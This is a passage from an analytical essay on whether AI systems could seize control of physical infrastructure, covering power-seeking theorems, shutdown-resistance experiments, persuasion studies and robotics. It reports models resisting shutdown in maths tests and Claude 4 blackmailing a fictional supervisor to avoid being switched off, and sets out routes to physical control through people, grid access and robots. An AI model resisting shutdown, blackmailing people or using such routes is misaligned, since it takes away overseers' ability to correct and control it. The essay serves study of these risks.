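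Their factor of ten is the weakest part of the calculation. If the first of the two formulas above is closer to the truth, even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would only double output, and the large safety margin in their conservative scenario would be worth nothing. The point about averages is sound, but it gives less support to the case for machine control than to their own conclusion. A century of progress in mathematics would change the world in many ways without digging a single mine. A system that wanted to run its own industry would need progress in metallurgy, chemistry and machinery, where experiments matter most. (MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take over the physical work in time, so for them this is a delay.)

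The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much slower change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products each happen at their own pace, and they expect use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind capability. Factory electrification is the standard example of such a lag. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big improvements came decades later, when they redesigned whole buildings around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI systems won't do much better than well-trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining uncertainty can't be eliminated.

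*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. The objection is strongest where AI systems could do the adapting themselves. An AI system might be able to redesign a factory, which electricity couldn't do, and a company that develops AI can use it without waiting for hesitant customers. Still, as long as an AI system depends on outside firms for equipment and labour, it has to move at their pace. The lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore better evidence about how soon AI systems will gain control of physical industry than about how fast they could move afterwards.

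### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

If the need for experiments limits what intelligence can achieve, AI should advance faster in mathematics than in laboratory science. A mathematical proof needs no samples or laboratory equipment. An ordinary program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures within hours. A biologist usually has to make an enzyme before testing an idea about it.

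In September 2026, disputes about AI discoveries arose in both fields. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem, and that a leading mathematician responded that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution for some time. His complaint raised the question of where the ideas came from, but other mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct without relying on either party's account.

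The other dispute concerned an enzyme system. On 23 September, Anthropic, which had set up a biology research group that spring, announced that agents running its Claude models had made their first discovery. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the researchers asked the agents to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input and sent the researchers 19 reports. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a repeating pattern. It resembled the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system from which scientists developed modern gene editing.

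The search was impressive because of its scale. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software looks only for features someone specified in advance, while human experts can notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

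Laboratory tests then showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. The preprint does not show that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and Anthropic doesn't know what the system does. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, as saying that the results are very interesting but preliminary, and don't demonstrate gene editing. The agents found the system in less than a day, but learning what it does will require experiments.

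Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the agents found it independently. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished, he said he and his colleagues had been studying the enzymes since he came across them in 2022. They had also shared drafts and unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Another scientist in the field confirmed that many colleagues knew of Mestre's research.

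The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA. The transcripts are evidence of how the agent reached its result, but they can't rule out that something in its training made the right place look promising. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, we can learn little from the case about what AI systems can discover by themselves. If Anthropic is correct, the agents found something new, but they found it in data that other people had already collected, including a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA in infected bacteria, so even then the case doesn't show an AI system replacing experiments.

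AI systems do better in laboratory work when existing data covers the problem well. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had tried to design small proteins that bind to 15 targets and had succeeded for 14, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). That kind of design draws on protein structures that researchers had measured over decades.

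A further Anthropic project, from November 2026, tested predictions about vaults, hollow structures that biologists discovered in animal cells in 1986 and whose function is still unknown. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for possible bacterial and viral versions, and helped researchers choose 44 genes to test in *E. coli* bacteria. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that 15 of these genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and that 7 of the 15 proteins formed vault-like structures. Some of the other 37 genes may have failed for reasons that have more to do with *E. coli* than with Claude's choices, but nobody knew which genes would fail until the researchers tested them.

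The project also showed that AI can speed up laboratory work. With Claude's help, the researchers cut the time to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and Claude built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But some of its other suggestions led to useless experiments. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, told *Science* it was hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). The bioinformatician Yuzhen Ye thought the work had relied on traditional experiments at least as much as on AI.

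## Why an AI system might seek control of what it runs on

The third claim in the chain is that a system that had worked out how to run a power station would also have a reason to take one over. The usual argument is that electricity, hardware and spare parts help with almost any lasting goal, so a system with ordinary aims might seek control of them as a means. The argument doesn't require the system to enjoy power or fear death. Here, a system "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.

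### Survival and resources as means

This argument rests on instrumental convergence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) called self-protection and the acquisition of resources "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means because they raise the chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations.

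A system whose only goal was to keep an unbroken record of earthquakes for the next hundred years would have reasons to seek control of what it runs on. A blackout would leave a gap in the record, so the system would have reason to secure a backup power supply. Because disks wear out, it would also have reason to stockpile spares, and then to make sure that somebody keeps producing them. Its operators might cancel the project, which gives it a reason to make that difficult. The same reasoning extends to the factories that make its parts, and eventually to the land and energy those factories use. It would apply equally to a system with a different goal, such as breeding better roses.

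The argument needs four premises about the system:

1. Its goal concerns the outside world. A chess program that ranks moves only by their effect on the board has no use for a spare disk.
2. It cares about the distant future. If it values each day half as much as the day before, a result ten days away counts for about a thousandth of the same result today, and a generator that arrives next month is almost worthless. If the value falls by only 1 percent a day, the result keeps 90 percent of its value.
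3. It knows what it depends on. A system that has no idea it runs on a particular machine can't plan to protect that machine.
4. It has a real prospect of success. Suppose ordinary work under supervision would achieve 60 percent of what the system is after, seizing control would achieve all of it, and a failed attempt would achieve nothing. An attempt then makes sense only if it is more than 60 percent likely to succeed.

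Developers may well make the first premise true on purpose, because, as Bales points out, it is useful to be able to point an AI system at a goal. He adds that training might also produce goal-driven systems without anyone intending it. The fourth premise depends on the system's surroundings as much as on the system, and it could become true gradually as people hand over more of the equipment. (On another view, substrate-needs convergence, selection among machines could lead to a similar result without any goals.)

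### Keeping running, gaining resources and excluding others

The earthquake system might install a battery to keep itself running. It might also rent a second data centre to gain more resources, or exclude others by cutting the nearby town off from the grid so that the town's demand can never cause a blackout. Only excluding others comes close to dominating the substrate, and the claim that a system would do this needs the most argument.

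A system with a reason to keep running has a reason to keep gathering resources only if more resources keep helping. For example, a second copy of the earthquake record protects it against fire, but a thousandth copy adds almost nothing. Bales notes that more money usually does help achieve a goal more fully, so some systems might keep having a reason to gather more. Even then, a system would have reason to exclude people only if their use of the resources interfered with its goal, trading or sharing would work less well, and it cared little enough about what happened to them.

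In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it (Thorstad, 2026). The case for catastrophe needs a third claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument that considers one goal at a time leaves out how an agent's goals can limit one another.

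Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap even in the first claim. Saying that a resource helps with a goal requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Buying a generator may make an unbroken record more likely than doing nothing would. But if the purchase alarms the operators, it may make the record less likely than asking them to buy one would. Sharadin argues that neither this kind of account nor one based on how well an action fits a goal supports the dangerous form of convergence.

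### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process with a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead counting γᵗ times as much as one now. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means a long horizon.

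Let V*(s, γ) be the highest total that the agent could achieve starting from state s. An observer who doesn't know which rewards the agent cares about can average this over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues define power as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent has a lot of power in this sense if it could do well by many different standards.

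Suppose operators are about to switch a system off. The system can let them, and then it stays off permanently. Or it can stay on and settle permanently into one of three occupations: mapping the seabed, translating novels or designing bridges. If the rewards of these four end states are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward for "off" averages 1/2 and the best of the other three averages 3/4. The system's POWER is also 1/2 once it is off and 3/4 while it is on and still free to choose.

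Any four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 5, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A system that maximises its long-run average reward heads for the state with the highest reward. That state is "off" in six of the 24 cases, and in the other 18 the system does best by staying on.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If "off" is best in a particular case, exchanging its reward with that of mapping the seabed makes staying on best. Repeating the exchange restores the original case, so no two cases turn into the same one. At least half of all cases must therefore favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a result of this kind for many environments in which shutdown is a dead end. In the example, exchanges with the other two occupations give two more cases for each original one, which raises the share to three-quarters. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli derive the same fraction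 for a similar small environment in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The majority can be larger when there are more ways to stay on, and they suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

But "most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be much more likely than others in practice. Designers usually try to specify good rewards. The theorem also concerns agents that behave optimally and can always see which state they are in, while real systems rarely do either. Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They do conjecture that agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the shutdown theorem doesn't establish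 this.

A move that brings more power does not always serve the agent better. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with 2/3. If the rewards are random, the first move is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for the remaining goals. Likewise, a system with one definite job may do better by working on that job than by gathering resources for jobs it will never have.

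### What counting can and can't establish

Thorstad shows how much the count depends on how one describes the options. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it never returns. With 12 states in the example above, Dreamland would contain 12 of the 15 end states, and 80 percent of rearrangements would favour going there. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. One could object that an intelligent system would see that all 12 states amount to being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with that objection, but if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what a system will do.

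In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives an argument about survival that avoids most of this difficulty. He compares the sets of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent could bring about from different positions. If a system that stays on could, by doing nothing, get everything it would get by being off, then staying on can't be worse for it, whatever its goal, and will be strictly better for some goals. This argument doesn't require counting states. Tarsney also proves that when one position extends an agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, an agent with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly prefer that position and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

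Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely this clean, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Buying a backup generator, for example, costs money and may make the operators suspicious. When neither set of possibilities contains the other, the agent's choice can depend on what it wants. He expects convergence to be a better guide for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because they give up less to get it. Shutdown poses another difficulty, because staying on and doing nothing is not equivalent to being off if the system cares that it has disobeyed an order to stop or is still using its operators' electricity.

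The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also assumed that an agent's desires are random, and found a narrower set of tendencies. As Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports, Gallow's agents tend to preserve their options, to preserve their current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. These tendencies can conflict. Seizing a power grid might give a system more options later, but the attempt itself would leave a great deal to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow told a commenter that he had no idea which tendency would win in a particular decision. (Even the preservation of goals is in dispute: Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.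 If they are right, a system has less reason to resist retraining than people often assume.)

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, comes closest to deriving the exclusion of others. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent decides how much of its resources to spend in each. Spending can produce new resources, and the agent can save the rest for later. If the agent doesn't care about a region's condition, it prefers to drain the region whenever the resources would achieve more elsewhere. For example, if people grow wheat in a valley and the agent is indifferent to them, it takes the valley's water as soon as it has a better use for it. If it cares about the farmers, the result depends on how much it cares compared with what it could do with the water, and the model doesn't determine how much a trained system would care.

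### How training chooses among goals

Developers don't choose a system's goals at random. Thorstad considers an agent that values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have become one. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her, but giving a decent person the options of blackmail and murder hardly makes them more dangerous. How likely an agent is to do harm depends on how it came to have its values, which the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't account for.

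Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the model. Suppose a system learns a reward function that leads to ideal behaviour in every situation it meets during training. Many reward functions do this, and they can differ completely about situations the system hasn't met. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of them. Under that assumption, a swapping argument like the earlier one applies to a new situation where the system can choose shutdown or one of several ways of continuing, and the system is again unlikely to choose shutdown.

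The weak point is the assumption of equal likelihood. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes. On this assumption, the system would be as likely as not to steal an unattended albino snake, because albino snakes never came up in training. Present models generalise much better than that, since they learn what theft is and apply the concept to new cases. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop should usually do so in unfamiliar circumstances.

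"Usually" still allows for serious failures. Thorstad himself cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when placed where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems gain experience, and that no known case comes near a willingness to disempower humanity. A system would be willing to do that only if it gave human disempowerment far too little weight, or valued some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh any harm to people.

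Thorstad offers a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that language models would do neither. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with real equipment and a strong incentive, since a system can describe a moral rule correctly and still break it. Tarsney cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't by itself guarantee any particular final goal. Good training might still give a system decent goals, but developers can't rely on greater intelligence to do so.

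### A request to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about shutdown that doesn't assume the agent's goals are random. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six assumptions, the agent tries to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and tries to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. An agent that leaves the decision to people must therefore be close to indifferent about whether the button is pressed, which is hard to combine with being good at a job.

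Thorstad answers with an example about his dog. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. A request can change an agent's preference in two ways. If the agent cares about what people want, obeying now matters to it. If it thinks people may know something it doesn't, their request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human wishes uses this second effect. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, which rules out the first effect. The second is limited because a system that thought it understood the situation better than its operators might ignore their request. Researchers would need experiments to find out how strongly a request affects a real model.

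### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test so far. The researchers gave 13 leading models maths problems that the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

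Resistance rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they made clear that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

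The models may have been trying to survive, or they may have been following an instruction to finish the problems, with no clear sign that the shutdown notice outranked it. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models with clearer instructions that explained how to comply, and the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, which should have made the models resist more once they learned they faced deletion.

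The explanation that the models were trying to finish the task is partly compatible with Omohundro's, though. His argument requires only that a system have a goal that shutdown would interrupt, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, and solving the maths problems was such a goal. The experiments don't show whether the models reasoned that they had to keep running in order to finish, or followed one instruction and gave too little weight to another. The second problem would be easier to correct with better instructions and training, but it could still be dangerous in an emergency, when operators may not have time to work out the right wording.

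Thorstad argues that the study gives little support to fears of catastrophe. It used one kind of task, nothing harmful followed if a model continued, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons not to apply the 95 percent rate from a maths test to a power station. But the remaining 2 percent would matter if it carried over to ordinary use, where it would mean 200 failures in every 10,000 shutdowns, and nobody knows whether it would carry over. The three models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

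In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 had access to emails from which it could infer that a fictional supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Evidently, a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong can still resort to it. But because the emails contained both a threat to the model and a means of responding to it, the result shows only that such behaviour is possible, not how often it would occur in ordinary work.

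The maths test and the blackmail scenario both concern continued operation. Neither tested whether a model would gather hardware it didn't need or keep other people from using a resource. Blackmail is a way of controlling someone, but here it served to prevent one shutdown. A person could also give a system a reason to seek wider control. In the maths test, the reason to continue came from an instruction to finish a list of problems. Similarly, if someone told a capable system to secure a region's electricity against every competitor, it would have a reason to exclude others without developing that aim by itself.

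## How software gets things done in the physical world

The fourth claim in the chain is that a system with a reason to secure a region's electricity could also find a way to do the physical work, like opening a valve or connecting a cable. Software produces only signals, such as a sentence on a screen or a number sent to a motor, and an actuator has to turn them into movement. A system that begins as software could use people, machinery that computers already control, robots or automated laboratories as actuators.

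### People

People are the most versatile actuators, because the same person can carry a box, splice a cable and unlock a door. A message is enough to get them to act if they have a reason to. An AI system could hire them, persuade them, or advise a manager who gives them orders.

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and acts through email, a phone line and the card. The staff do the physical work.

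Recruiting people was fairly easy. When a café run by another Andon agent needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026). Managing them was harder. One of the shop's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon described this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, which overstates Luna's role.

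The shop has also lost money. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent a similar amount on the AI model itself. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and Andon had to step in several times because the agent didn't reliably follow labour law. According to a passage quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent at the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

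Better models may stop making such mistakes, but the agent would still depend legally on Andon, which signed the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay. An agent without a sponsor would have to find a person or company willing to sign leases and employ staff for it, or hire people informally for small jobs.

An agent with little money might try persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

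| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds,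 and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A workforce that an AI system had won over by argument would need frequent reminders. But a single act, such as making a donation or letting someone into a building, can happen before the effect wears off. The participants were paid volunteers who were talking to strangers by text and risked at most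 a pound, so the experiments don't show whether an AI system could talk an engineer into risking their job.

A system can also act through people who have come to rely on its advice. In 2016 a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was recommending cooling settings for the company's data centres, and operators applied the recommendations they accepted. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, so by 2018 they had let the system adjust the cooling directly, without anyone deceiving or pressuring them.

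### Machinery that computers already control

Every five minutes, the 2018 cooling system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It chose the combination it predicted would use the least energy while staying within safety limits. A separate local controller checked the instructions before carrying them out. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent. The operators had given the system its access and set its limits, and they could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

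Software usually controls industrial machinery by reading sensors and adjusting settings, often faster and more accurately than a person could. But it can only adjust what somebody has fitted with a motor or a switch. It can slow down a pump with a worn bearing, for example, but a technician has to replace the bearing.

On a power grid, software sends power stations new output targets every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. Protective relays use their own measurements to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, faster than any person could react. Human dispatchers make the decisions that need judgement or affect people's safety, such as which district to cut off in an emergency or when to reconnect a line that a crew has been repairing.

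Control systems can also carry out commands from someone who has no right to use them. In December 2015, intruders got into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours, largely by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. An AI agent that acted outside its permitted scope could use the same kind of access as the intruders did.

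Software can move more things in warehouses and factories, but each machine has a narrow job. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Software plans the routes of machines that carry shelves or carts, while people still pick up many of the awkward items and clear jams. In a factory, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the machines through fixed sequences. Engineers decide who may change the sequences, and emergency stop buttons normally cut the power through separate safety circuits. A system with full access to a bottling line could speed it up or stop it, but couldn't make it produce circuit boards.

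### Robots

Robots could remove that limit if one machine could do many jobs, but most of those now in factories can't. A typical industrial arm repeats a programmed motion for years to within a fraction of a millimetre, but if the parts arrive in a different position, an engineer may have to reprogram it. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and that the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

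Humanoid robots are supposed to be more adaptable, but there are far fewer of them. The federation first counted them in 2026 and found that manufacturers had sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that many buyers wanted them to generate training data rather than to do a job, and that carmakers typically test fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

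Much of the hope for adaptable robots rests on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. These recordings pair the robot's camera images from each moment with how the operator moved the arm.

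Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows how a language model can control a robot. Its developers divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps and represented each step by a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. The model could then continue an instruction with a movement the way it would continue a sentence with a word. One output might be a command to move the robot's arm two centimetres left, turn the wrist slightly and close the gripper. After the robot carries this out, its cameras take new images and the model predicts the next movement. Some newer models generate a short sequence of movements at once, so the arm doesn't have to pause while the model computes.

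With this approach, knowledge from text and pictures carries over to movement. RT-2 could handle some objects that had never appeared in its robot recordings. In unfamiliar situations, it succeeded in about 62 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that letting its model learn from its own practice had more than doubled the rate at which it completed some difficult tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved its failures.

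A robot that repeats one job in a fixed place can do much better than 62 percent. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours of running time. The company aimed to place over 99 percent of the parts correctly, and said the robots' forearms failed more often than any other component. At 72 parts an hour, 99 percent accuracy would still mean a mistake about every 80 minutes, which is tolerable only if someone is nearby to correct it. Mistakes also add up in longer jobs, so a 20-step repair in which each step succeeds 99 percent of the time would go right only about 82 percent of the time.

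Price is less of an obstacle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot works as fast as the person. One that worked at a quarter of that speed and spent half its time charging or under repair would need almost a year, before counting the cost of repairs.

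### Whether robots lack touch or intelligence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that better models will be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are training their robots on the wrong data. They rely on videos of people using their hands, but a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

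Brooks doubts that machines could learn dexterity from enough video the way they learned speech, images and language from huge amounts of data, because that data was not raw. Speech systems, for example, start from signals that engineers had learned to process so that a listener at the other end of a telephone line could understand them. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, sending it elsewhere and playing it back. He adds that nobody has built a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for real industrial use. In September 2025 he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from a solution. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells computers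 for robots and Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels.

Binder thinks the bottleneck is control, not hardware. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which consist of two rigid fingers without any sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such simple equipment, he argues, an AI system with the same understanding could do it too. Production equipment could also change to suit machines. A robot doesn't need fingers to grip a drill if an engineer can mount the drill on its arm. (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about the same question.)

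The match experiment gives some support to both sides. Numb fingertips made the woman much slower, but she still lit the match, and the delay might not matter for a robot that works all night. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and she had a lifetime of experience with touch.

Remote control can test, one task at a time, whether a robot lacks good enough hardware or only good enough control. If a skilled operator can do a job using only the robot's own cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough. If the operator fails, a better model may fail too. Surgery by remote manipulator supports Binder's view. But Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that current training methods achieve a precision of one to three centimetres, and notes that operators get no useful feedback about force at the robot's wrists. That is adequate for folding towels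 but not for plugging in a small connector.

The two forecasts are also about different things. Brooks predicts when humanoids trained by today's methods will be able to take over jobs designed for human hands. Binder asks what would happen if AI could already do all the cognitive work that people do, and allows robots of any shape. Both could be right if capable AI arrives late, or if it arrives soon and industry redesigns its work around simple grippers. If Binder is right about control, a software update could make thousands of existing robots more useful overnight, but if the hands are inadequate, someone has to invent better ones and build factories to make them.

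### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory uses robots and computer-controlled instruments mainly to produce information. The system sends it a list of experiments and can use the resulting measurements to choose the next ones. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days. The robot moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, measured out ingredients and recharged itself, while software used each batch of results to choose the next mixtures. The search found a mixture about six times more active than the one it started with.

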